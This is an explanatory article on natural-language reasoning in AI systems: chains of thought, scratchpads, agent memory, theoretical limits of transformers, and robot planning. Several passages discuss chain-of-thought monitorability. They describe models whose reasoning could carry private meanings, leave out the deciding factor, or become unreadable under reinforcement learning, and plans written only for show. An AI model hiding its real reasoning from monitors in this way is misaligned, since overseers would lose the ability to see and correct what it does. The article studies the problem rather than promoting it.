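# Natural language as an AI system's internal monologue: planning in words and the risks of relying on them

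## What an internal monologue is in an AI system

An AI system's internal monologue is the text it writes for its own later use. A chatbot may work through a sum line by line before it replies. A coding assistant may keep a list of bugs to fix and return to it after each repair. The name comes from an analogy with human inner speech, the silent talk that accompanies much planning and problem solving. Such text matters to researchers because systems seem to manage long tasks better with it, and because people can read it, unlike the numbers inside a neural network.

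### How the text gets written

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes how GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, learned from hundreds of gigabytes of human writing. In each training example, the correct answer was the token that came next in the original text. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and in an ordinary language model it produces one token. Software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

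Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that a forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so the model cannot spend more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one before it produces an output. If the first token has to be the answer, the model gets one pass to work it out. The amount of text the model can read at one time, its context window, is also limited. It was 1,024 tokens for the largest model in Nye and colleagues' programming experiments. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless software copies it back in.

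A model can get around the fixed amount of computation in a forward pass by writing down intermediate results. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers the way a schoolchild does. To add 29 and 57, the model first copies out the problem with a carry of 0. On the next line, it writes the last digit of the answer, 6, and a carry of 1. On the third line, it puts an 8 in front of the 6 and sets the carry back to 0, and then it gives the answer, 86. Each line takes little computation because the line above holds the result it depends on.

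An agent is a language model run in a loop. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, carries them out with tools or a robot body, and adds the results to the context window as text, from which the model writes the next command. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes such a loop for robots. The robot had a library of skills (actions it could already carry out), each with a short description in words. The model chose a skill, other components reported in text whether the action had worked or what objects were in view, and the report was added to the prompt for the next choice. These loops can now run for a long time. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model defeated the video game's final boss after just over a day of joint play, writing 2,783 JavaScript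 programs and using about $520 worth of tokens.

A model's chain of thought is the part of its monologue that it writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. At first, users had to prompt a model to write one. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an ordinary model's chain of thought is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model's training mostly rewards the final answer, and it shapes the chain of thought only through whether that text helped the model reach the answer.

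### What counts and what does not

An AI system's internal monologue is all the text the system writes for its own later use, including reasoning, plans, notes and recorded observations. The system includes more than the language model. When a success detector on Huang and colleagues' robot writes that an action failed, that line is part of the monologue even though the language model did not write it, because the system produced it and uses it. The model's restatement of a user's request is also part of the monologue, but the request itself is not, because the user wrote it.

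Other writers use the term in two narrower senses, both of which the wide definition covers. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, uses it for prompting techniques that make a model solve problems step by step. Huang and colleagues use it for the running mix of plans and feedback in a robot's prompt.

Text is part of an AI system's internal monologue if the system uses it in what it does next, whether or not the user sees it. When a chatbot prints a worked solution with the result at the bottom, the working is monologue because the result depends on it. An answer is written for the user, but it can also become monologue if the user asks a follow-up question, because the model reads the answer again and may build on it.

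An explanation written after the answer is easier to rule out, since a model writes from left to right and nothing in the explanation can affect an answer already on the page. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by reversing the order. On school mathematics problems, models that gave the answer first and the reasoning second did about as well as models that wrote no reasoning at all. Reynolds and McDonell had already warned that once a model has committed to a verdict, the text that follows can only rationalise it. One of their printed examples shows the trouble nicely. GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)) where f(x) = x × x. It wrote 27 straight away, then correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, and then concluded 27 again. (The answer is 81.)

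During a forward pass, numbers called activations flow from layer to layer inside the network. The network does a lot of computation this way that no readable text expresses, which is called opaque reasoning. However, Korbak and colleagues note that in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through written tokens. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text somewhere, though many shorter ones don't.

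Four awkward cases show where the edges of the definition are.

**A to-do list that the agent rereads** is the plainest form of internal monologue. If the software never puts the list back into the context window, the list can't usefully serve as working memory, even though the agent wrote it for later use.

Whether a code comment counts as internal monologue depends on who reads it. The printed version of the 29 + 57 example has comments beside the sums, but these don't count because Nye and colleagues added them for human readers and the model never learned to write them. A comment does count if an agent leaves it in a program and relies on it an hour later, when the program breaks. Many comments serve both a human colleague and the agent, and there seems little point in assigning them to one or the other.

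A plan written only to please the user is not internal monologue if we judge by its purpose. But it stays in the context window, where it may still steer the agent's later steps. Its wording can't settle whether it counts as monologue, because a plan written for show and a plan the agent uses can be identical. A better test is to change the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Korbak and colleagues suggest the same kind of check for chains of thought.

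**A summary of hidden reasoning.** When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the company kept the raw chain of thought from users and showed a summary that a model had written, as OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains. For a later model, o3-mini, OpenAI described a further step in which the model reviews the raw text, removes unsafe content and simplifies complicated ideas, according to Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). A summary like that is a text about the monologue, for the user's benefit. The model did not work from it. (If an agent condenses its own notes and carries on from the condensed version, that summary is monologue.)

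People sometimes confuse a model's raw chain of thought with a summary of it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI telling a reporter that the company had released the chain of thought behind a celebrated mathematical proof. OpenAI had actually released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw text, so outsiders who study what these companies publish are usually not studying the monologue itself.

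### Where the idea came from

The practice began with hobbyists. Gwern recounts that in July 2020 people were trying out GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface and through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on it. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication, but players found that it could often reach the right answer if they staged a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem one step at a time. Gwern's bibliography, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, traces some of the first examples to the video game boards of 4chan, where one player used this method with a character called Holo the Wise Wolf.

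Zachary Robertson (2020) was more methodical in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*. He got GPT-3 to propose a way of adding up a list, then ran two copies of it, one to extract the first item and one to keep the running total. This worked, with mistakes on the larger additions. A commenter on the post fairly observed that in demonstrations of this kind, the human does some of the work by feeding it into the context. Reynolds and McDonell acknowledged in February 2021 that a person had guided the model through the early examples, and they proposed stock phrases that could guide it instead, such as an invitation to split the problem into steps.

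Reynolds and McDonell cited the GPT-3 users' 2020 posts in 2021, so there is little doubt that chains of thought predate 2022, the year given by some accounts, including Quanta Magazine's. The basic idea is older. Wei and colleagues credit work from 2017 that trained a model from scratch to write intermediate steps in words. The GPT-3 users found that a large general-purpose model would do this on request.

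In the academic versions that followed, Nye and colleagues trained models to write in what they called a scratchpad. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues used a few worked examples in the prompt instead of this training, and called the method chain-of-thought prompting. Both a scratchpad and a chain of thought are tokens in a context window, but a recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), still separates them on the grounds that a scratchpad is a workspace for storing and reusing results, whereas a chain of thought only lists them in order.

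Huang and colleagues named their robot system *Inner Monologue* later in 2022, but they did not coin the phrase. Gwern's bibliography lists a GPT-3 user who wrote about the model's "internal monologue" in 2020. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison suggested thinking of it as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompt. OpenAI had trained the model to reason this way without the prompt.

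### The argument in four premises

All this has encouraged a general claim, that natural language can serve an AI system as both its working memory and its instruction set. Working memory is the store that holds what a system currently needs in order to continue a task. An instruction set, in ordinary computing, is the repertoire of commands that a processor can carry out. Laid out in steps, the case for relying on written reasoning goes like this:

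1. Text can hold the state of a task: what the system has done, what it has found and what remains.
2. Text can specify the next step, in a form that the system can act on.
3. Writing steps out improves results.
4. People can read the text, and so can follow what the system is doing.

In the addition example, state and instruction are hard to separate. The carry of 1 is a stored value, and it also determines what the model should write next. The comparison with a computer is loose, though, because a processor executes a command exactly, while a language model reads a sentence and predicts a continuation. Reynolds and McDonell called prompting "programming in natural language", but warned in the same passage that natural language is indeterministic and far more complex than a programming language. An instruction in words makes some next steps much more likely than others but doesn't guarantee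 any of them. According to the survey, a scratchpad preserves state without checking that each change of state is valid, so if the model writes a wrong carry, the next line will use it.

The premise about results also needs care, because longer text gives the model more forward passes whatever the words are. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write only a row of dots before answering, and the models did about as well as they did with no reasoning. The content of the steps therefore seems to have mattered, at least in their setting.

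Evidence about memory, instruction or better results doesn't establish that people can understand the text. A system could store its state just as well in ordinary words to which it had given private meanings. Korbak and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They argue that the transformer architecture requires a model to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, but they say only that humans can understand the text "by default". William Merrill, who co-authored a 2024 experiment in which rows of dots successfully replaced readable reasoning, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees the chain of thought has to mean anything.

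A model can also write clear sentences that have little effect on its answer. Even text that is clear and does affect the answer may leave out the deciding factor. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought states the factors that produced the answer, and it matters to anyone who hopes to catch misbehaviour by reading the monologue.

Korbak and colleagues attribute the current readability of these texts to the models' early training on human writing, which inclines them to use words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to preserve that tendency, and they warn that much more of this training could erode the tendency even as the answers keep improving.

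## Written text as working memory

The idea that text can hold the state of a task starts from the fact that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent calculations a single pass can perform. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

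Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe writing a token as resetting the "depth" of the intermediate result to zero, because the next pass can apply all its layers to that result. They argue that T written steps raise the number of serial calculations to T, which, unlike the number of layers, can grow with the problem.

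### A multiplication with and without written steps

Suppose a model has to multiply 347 by 68, and each token is a single digit. If it has to answer straight away, it writes 2, 3, 5, 9 and 6, with one forward pass for each. The outer digits are fairly easy. Rounding to 350 × 70 gives 24,500, so the answer probably starts with a 2, and the last digit has to be 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. The 5 in the middle is much harder because it depends on five of the six single-digit products and on the carries from the two columns to its right. The network has to work this out in its activations before it writes the 5, and the 2 and 3 already in the text are little help.

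To multiply 347 by 68, a model that can write partial products first writes 347 × 8 = 2776, then 347 × 60 = 20820, and then adds the two to get 23596. It can work out the first product digit by digit. Since 7 × 8 is 56, it writes 6 and carries 5. Then 4 × 8 plus 5 is 37, so it writes 7 and carries 3. Finally, 3 × 8 plus 3 is 27, which completes 2776. The whole multiplication takes eleven small operations (six single-digit products and five columns of addition), none harder than 4 × 8 + 5. Once 2776 is in the text, the model no longer needs the carries that led to it.

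However, limited depth doesn't make it impossible to multiply long numbers in one pass. As Li and colleagues note, a circuit of constant depth can multiply two numbers of any length because much of the work can be done in parallel. GPT-3's failures at multiplication in 2020 therefore reflect what that model had learned to do in a single pass, not a limit on all transformers. To show that writing is necessary, theorists need a task whose steps are hard to do in parallel.

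### What the theorems prove

In a shell game with five cups of different colours, the dealer rearranges the cups again and again, and the player has to give the final order. The obvious method is to track the order after every move. With three or four cups, a parallel shortcut works for any number of moves, but most theorists believe that no such shortcut exists for five.

To make this precise, they model a forward pass as a circuit. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Each gate can compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, over as many inputs as it likes. Earlier work had shown that a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out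 what written steps add, for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably leaves out the five cups |
| About log n | Little more. It probably still can't tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the five cups |
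| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

The row for log n steps shows that a short chain adds little. Li and colleagues explain that if the model writes log n tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are only about n chains it could have written. A wide enough circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one that is consistent, so the writing adds no real depth.

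In the proof behind the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer could use its text as memory to imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. A Turing machine keeps its memory on a tape and can overwrite it, but a language model can only add to the end of its text. Each token therefore records a change to the tape, and the model works out what a cell holds now by looking back for the latest change to that cell.

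Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks closer to school mathematics: evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime so that each number fits in one token. They prove that a transformer of fixed depth can't directly answer problems of every size unless its own size grows faster than any polynomial. If it can write out the usual working step by step, five layers of constant width are enough for expressions and four for equations. They call the gain "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

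Being able to reread the text matters too. Feng and colleagues prove that a recurrent network of constant size, which carries a fixed amount of information forward and can't look back, fails at both tasks even when it writes in the same format.

These results depend on several assumptions. The claims about what a single pass can't do mostly rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains the five-cup problem. Hardly anyone doubts this conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the numbers inside the network grow slowly with the length of the text, and their positive results require an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. Li and colleagues keep the precision constant, which is more realistic but makes a single pass too weak to tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.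 However, their construction allows a different network for every input length, while a real model uses the same network for all of them.

### What trained models do

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their positive results don't imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. The negative results do apply to trained models, because if no setting of the weights solves a problem, training can't find one. But these results hold only once the input is long enough, and they don't specify that length for a given model.

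He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps some small transformers could track without writing anything down. In the task, which closely resembles the shell game, the model has to combine a sequence of rearrangements drawn from a set of 60. A network with two layers could keep track of roughly the first 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110, so each doubling of the layers roughly quadrupled the number. If anything like this holds for large models, which have far more layers, they may be able to do fairly long calculations without written steps.

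When the researchers trained the same networks to write the running result after each move, the networks solved every sequence they were given, up to the maximum length of 128. He and colleagues then let a trained model write its chain, replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

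These experiments also show that training can fail to find a solution the model could carry out. On one related task, a fixed-depth shortcut would let a model answer perfectly without writing, but the models trained without a chain didn't find it. They learned the part of the answer that simple counting can supply, guessed the rest, and scored 25% on the longest inputs. When He and colleagues trained models to write the running results only at regular intervals, the models never scored above chance. At least for short gaps, this looks like a failure of training, because a single pass can combine several rearrangements.

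Feng and colleagues had more encouraging results. They trained small transformers on a million examples of each task, with the working included, and three layers were enough for near-perfect scores. On the hardest equations, that meant getting about 500 tokens in a row right. Networks with up to five layers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. The models that wrote out their working also handled slightly longer expressions than any they had trained on (16 to 18 operators, after training on up to 15). However, the researchers had supplied a correct method for the models to copy, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn to use written memory from demonstrations but does not show whether it would discover the method itself.

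General-purpose models do much worse on this kind of problem than the theory allows. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, a written description of an object's starting orientation, one of 60 possible, and a list of rotations, and asked it to name the final orientation. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without the chain, it scored 3% at most. Nearly all of its accuracy came from the chain, but the model used it badly, since writing down one orientation per rotation would be enough to solve the task.

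### How errors build up

Splitting a task into steps makes each step easier, but it also creates more places to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps fail independently, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability p^k. A five-step chain succeeds about 59% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and about 95% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. The multiplication above takes eleven steps, so its success rates would be about 31% and 90%.

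Long chains need extremely reliable steps. If a model gets 99% of its 500-token solutions completely right, its average reliability per token has to be about 99.998%.

The formula doesn't account for how errors tend to cluster. A model that has learned the wrong rule for carrying, for example, will make the same mistake every time it carries. Suppose a model gets every step right on 90% of problems and every step wrong on the rest. It gets 90% of its steps right overall and completes 90% of its five-step chains, whereas the formula predicts 59%. The formula also doesn't account for steps differing in difficulty, and the hardest step may cause most of the failures.

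The formula also treats every mistake as fatal. Li and colleagues mention that a transformer can occasionally reach the right answer through a wrong chain, so some mistakes don't matter. The model can repair others. If it catches and fixes half of its errors, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, and five steps succeed 77% of the time. Agents rely heavily on such repairs to get through long tasks, as a later section describes. But one wrong carry can also spoil later steps that the model would otherwise have got right.

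### Memory in an agent

A chain of thought inside a single reply is the simplest kind of written memory. An agent, however, has to keep track of information over many calls to the model, which retains nothing between calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao et al., 2023) offers a framework for describing how agents do this. The framework comes from an older tradition in AI, in which programs kept symbols in a working memory and applied rules to rewrite it. The paper treats a language model as a similar rule that takes in a string and extends it, with a probability for each possible continuation.

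In their framework, working memory holds whatever the agent needs for its current decision: what it has just perceived, what it has worked out or looked up, and its active goals. Before each call to the model, the software builds a prompt from part of this memory. It then parses the model's output and saves the results back to working memory, for example as the name of an action and the details needed to carry it out. The context window may therefore contain only part of working memory.

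Here, reasoning means only reading from working memory and writing the result back to it. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, and learning writes something to long-term memory. Working out 347 × 8 and noting 2776 counts as reasoning, and so does condensing a page of observations into one line. The definition is useful because it replaces the vague question of whether an agent reasons with the question of what it reads and writes. However, a step counts as reasoning even if the new text is wrong.

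Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, point out that the framework doesn't specify how to build a good agent. They suggest borrowing designs from psychology and from older AI algorithms, and one of their examples relies on written memory. Some learning algorithms explore by counting how often they have visited each place and favouring those visited least. A language model can't keep a count between calls, so an agent that follows this method has to receive the counts as text, update them, and write them out again for the next round.

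*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) takes a functionalist approach to AI systems, identifying a mental state by the role it plays in the system. The paper is about consciousness, but the approach also fits an agent's notes, where a stored sentence counts as a belief, a desire or a plan because of what the system does with it. A household robot's memory might include "The mug is in the sink", "The user wants tea" and "Rinse the mug, then boil the kettle". The first sentence works as a belief if it came from what the robot observed and leads the robot to go to the sink when it needs a mug. The second describes the user, and works as the robot's own desire only if the robot chooses actions because they would help get tea made. The third is a plan only if the robot follows it.

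Changing a sentence can show whether the system uses it. If "sink" becomes "cupboard", the robot should open the cupboard. In the multiplication, if 2776 becomes 2766, a model that relies on its notes should answer 23586. If the model still answers 23596, it either never used that line or detected the error and redid the sum. The effect of deleting a sentence is harder to interpret, because the agent may recover the information from elsewhere, such as another note or the camera.

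Propositional interpretability, the project of working out a system's beliefs and goals from its internals, depends on the same distinction. A chain of thought is attractive here because it is already in words, but *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that it only helps with systems that reason with it. If we get any other system to produce one, the text plays no role in what the system does.

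He and colleagues ran a cruder version of the test on open-weight reasoning models. They altered whole chains of thought and then forced the models to answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on a harder set from the 2024 AIME competition. Shuffling the sentences made almost no difference (4.5 points at most), but shuffling the tokens lowered scores as much as removing the chain.

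Shuffling the chain could be harmless even if its steps depended on one another, because He and colleagues shuffled it after it was finished. By then it usually contained a sentence stating the answer, and the model only had to find it. When they kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the AIME problems, the model got 33% right, and the answer had already appeared in the kept half on 38% of the problems. So these tests mostly measure whether the model can look up a finished result. A better test of whether the earlier sentences served as working memory would be to change one partway through and let the model continue writing.

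### When meaningless text helps

In some experiments the content of the written text doesn't matter, although it should if the text is memory. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on two algorithmic tasks, one of which was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models couldn't solve the tasks when they answered at once, but they could when they wrote a row of dots first.

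He and colleagues have a convincing explanation. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can check many combinations in parallel and combine the results at the end, but dots don't let it compute more steps in sequence. That suits the search for three numbers, because no check depends on any other. In the shell game, every move depends on the one before, and a dot can't convey the current order because it is the same whatever the order is. This is consistent with their models performing at chance with filler, and with Wei and colleagues' finding that dots didn't help with school mathematics problems.

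Dots are also hard to learn to use. Pfau and colleagues found that their models needed specially designed training data before the dots helped at all. Even so, the experiment undermines the common inference that if a model does better after writing more, the words were responsible, at least on tasks that split into independent parts.

### How much a token can carry

Another objection is that words are a very narrow channel. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, because 2^17 is about 131,000. The network's internal state at a single position consists of thousands of numbers. If there are 4,096 of them with 16 bits each, the state takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The model seems to discard almost all of this information when it picks a token.

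The comparison is arithmetically correct but exaggerates the loss. Much of that capacity may be redundant or unused. More importantly, in Merrill and Sabharwal's description of the transformer, each new step can draw on the internal states at all earlier positions as well as on the token. The bottleneck applies only to results that need another round of processing from the first layer.

Many such results need only a few bits; the number 2776, for example, takes 12. In the construction Li and colleagues use for their main theorem, each written step records the one-bit output of a single logic gate, which is enough to carry out any computation of polynomial size. Recording so little at each step makes the chain longer but doesn't limit what it can eventually compute. Writing down a definite symbol may even help, since it stops small numerical errors from carrying over into the next step.

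The problem is more serious when the content is hard to put into words. A robot can note that there is a mug on the counter, but the exact angle of the handle, which the gripper needs, is awkward to describe. So is a face, or a hunch divided among twenty possible explanations. Sumers and colleagues allow for other kinds of data in working memory, but text is the default in the agents they survey, and software often turns images into captions. Any step that reads only the text can't use what the caption leaves out. Formal notation sometimes works better than prose. Liu and colleagues describe agents that write a short program and have an interpreter run it. That would also be the sensible way to multiply 347 by 68.

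In *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), Eric Drexler proposed a more radical replacement for natural language, which he called "quasilinguistic neural representations". He argued that natural language is a poor medium for neural networks because its vocabulary is a fixed list of separate symbols and its grammar is too limited. His alternative keeps the general structure of language but replaces each word with a vector of numbers, so meanings can vary gradually, and each sentence with a graph that explicitly links its parts. Systems could store, search, combine and share these structures, much as people do with documents. Because vectors can change by small amounts, ordinary training methods could improve the medium itself, which is difficult with a fixed vocabulary.

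Drexler's proposal is a real alternative to written text because a working memory needs parts that a system can store, find again and rearrange, but those parts don't have to be words. A system with richer parts would still need long chains of steps, however. He and colleagues argue that a constant number of steps through hidden vectors has the same limit as a constant number of written steps. The main drawback is that people would find it harder to check what the system is doing. Drexler hoped that people could translate much of the content into ordinary language, but they would then be relying on the translator as well as the system.

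## Turning a short instruction into executable steps

The second premise is that text can specify the next step in a form the system can act on. Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a household robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The robot has to turn that sentence into movements of its arm and wheels. This process, often called planning, involves several jobs, and a system can do one well and another badly.

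The sentence doesn't mention a sponge, where the spill is, or that the table should end up dry. Instruction expansion means filling in the steps and conditions that a short instruction leaves out. Task decomposition means splitting the goal into subtasks that the robot can do one at a time, such as finding a sponge, picking it up and taking it to the user. Grounding means tying each step to something the robot can do in its current situation. For example, to pick up the sponge, the robot needs to be able to grasp it and have it within reach.

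A language model can expand an instruction and break it into sensible steps but still produce a useless plan. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used the spilled drink to introduce SayCan, a robot system from Google. They point out that a language model on its own might suggest vacuuming up the spill, which doesn't help if the robot has no vacuum cleaner. SayCan planned to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the user, and the robot did this in a real kitchen. The user still had to wipe up the spill, because the robot's skills were for moving around, handling objects and using drawers.

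### How far the comparison with an instruction set goes

In SayCan, a language model read the user's request and chose one skill after another from a list of 551 until it chose "done". Each skill had a short description, such as "find a sponge". A policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements, received the description of each chosen skill and carried it out.

New skills are easy to add. To add drawer skills, Ahn and colleagues supplied a description of each skill, a way to estimate its chance of success, and an example for the prompt. The system then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. A robot can fail to carry out a valid instruction, for example by missing the drawer handle.

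Facebook AI's *Teaching AI to plan using language in a new open-source strategy game* (2019) gives a good example of how imprecise an instruction in words can be. The orders "send idle peasant to mine mineral" and "back to mine" should lead to the same action, but the second doesn't specify which units should move, so the model has to work that out from the state of the game.

On a fixed list of tasks, a robot may hardly need instructions in words. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports tests of a small robot model on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The model succeeded 97.6% of the time with instructions in words, 96.6% with an arbitrary label it had learned for each task instead, and 68.5% with no instruction. It needed something to identify the task, but a label worked almost as well as a sentence. Words should be more useful when the instruction is new, since a label for "wipe the table"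 contains no information about how to wipe a shelf.

### One model writes the orders and another carries them out

An experiment that predates GPT-3 gives a better idea of what the words contribute. In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) built a strategy game and had people play it in pairs. One player typed orders but couldn't touch the controls, and the other carried them out. The researchers collected 76,045 orders from 5,392 games, with about seven game actions for each order, and trained a separate model to imitate each role.

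The first model, the instructor, receives the state of the game and either issues a new order or keeps the current one. The most successful version picks the order from the 500 that people used most often. For each unit, the second model, the executor, then weighs the five most recent orders by their relevance to that unit, chooses one of seven types of action, such as attacking or gathering, and then chooses a target.

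This pair won 57.9% of its games and lost 30.5% against a model that imitated the human players' actions without using any orders. That model won 41.2% against a copy of itself, with many draws. Hu and colleagues' executor that treated each order as an indivisible label won 49.6%, so about half of the improvement came from having intermediate orders at all. An executor that used the individual words but ignored their sequence won 54.2%, and taking the sequence into account added the rest.

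The number of available orders also affected the win rate. With only 50 to choose from, the best instructor won 47.8% of its games. When the instructor itself treated orders as arbitrary labels, it won 49.7% with 250 orders but 43.1% with 500. This is probably because it had too few examples of each rare order to learn from, while the models that used words could learn about "build 3 dragons" from other orders about building or dragons.

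However, nothing stopped the instructor from giving impossible orders, such as attacking with a unit it didn't have. Hu and colleagues also found that the executor sometimes acted without an order. The system's transcript wouldn't explain those actions, which weakens Facebook AI's suggestion that understanding an action could be as simple as reading the transcript.

### Fitting free text to a list of allowed actions

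Hu and colleagues needed thousands of human examples. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tested whether a general language model already contained enough knowledge about housework to make such examples unnecessary. They used VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions, such as walking and opening, which combine with objects to make 47,522 allowed steps.

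In "Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners", GPT-3 received the name of a task, along with one example of another task and its plan, and wrote a plan without restrictions on its wording. Human judges rated 78% of its plans correct, compared with 70% of plans written by people, who had to use a restricted set of actions that made it harder to write a complete plan. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans were executable, meaning that they used only allowed actions and recognisable objects, and that each step was possible at that point. A plan that takes milk from a closed fridge fails, and so does one that uses "open TV" when the allowed action is "switch on".

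Their solution was to translate each step as the model wrote it:

1. Find the known task most similar to the new one and put its plan in the prompt as an example.
2. Have GPT-3 propose several versions of the next step.
3. Use a second language model to convert each proposal and each allowed step into a vector that represents its meaning.
4. Score each pairing of a proposal and an allowed step by the similarity of their vectors plus a weighted measure of how probable GPT-3 found the proposal.
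5. Add the highest-scoring allowed step to the prompt and repeat, stopping if no score is high enough.

The allowed step replaces GPT-3's wording in the prompt, so GPT-3 continues from a step the household simulator can execute. If GPT-3 wrote "mop up the drink with a paper towel", the closest allowed step might be "grab towel", and GPT-3 would then have to generate the steps for using the towel.

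With these changes, the share of GPT-3's plans that were executable rose from 8% to 73%, but the share that were correct fell from 78% to 66%. Some of this drop came from steps that combined several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which have no single good match. Other plans stopped too early, partly because the simulator lacked an action or object they needed. When the steps were translated only after the whole plan was finished, 40% of plans were executable, so it was important to give GPT-3 each translated step before it wrote the next one.

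Executability alone is a poor measure of a plan. Some of the smallest models produced more executable plans than the unaided GPT-3, mostly because they copied the example in the prompt and ignored the task. A more basic problem is that the score depends only on the plan's words, so "grab sponge" gets the same score whether the sponge is on the counter or in another house.

### SayCan's product of usefulness and feasibility

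SayCan fills this gap by estimating whether each skill would work in the robot's current situation. For an instruction i, a situation s and a skill with description ℓ, it chooses the skill with the highest value of

p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

The first factor comes from the language model. The prompt presents the task as a conversation in which the robot has begun to list what it would do, and the model gives the probability of each skill description as the next item. SayCan can't choose vacuuming because it isn't one of the available skills. The second factor comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it didn't, so the network's predicted reward estimates the probability of success. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with the probability given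 by the language model.

The following numbers are invented. The robot has heard about the spilled drink and hasn't yet located a sponge.

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |
| Find a drink can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Using the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. The product is higher for finding one first. Once the robot has found it, the software adds "find a sponge" to the prompt and recalculates the scores. If "pick up the sponge" now gets 0.60 from the language model and 0.80 from the success estimate, the product is 0.48 and the robot probably chooses that step. But the choice depends on accurate estimates. If the success network had wrongly given 0.70 for picking up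 the sponge at the start, the product would have been 0.315 and the robot would have tried to grasp a sponge that wasn't there.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, only 67% of the plans were correct. Letting the model write freely and then matching its words to skills, much as Huang and colleagues had done, produced correct plans 74% of the time.

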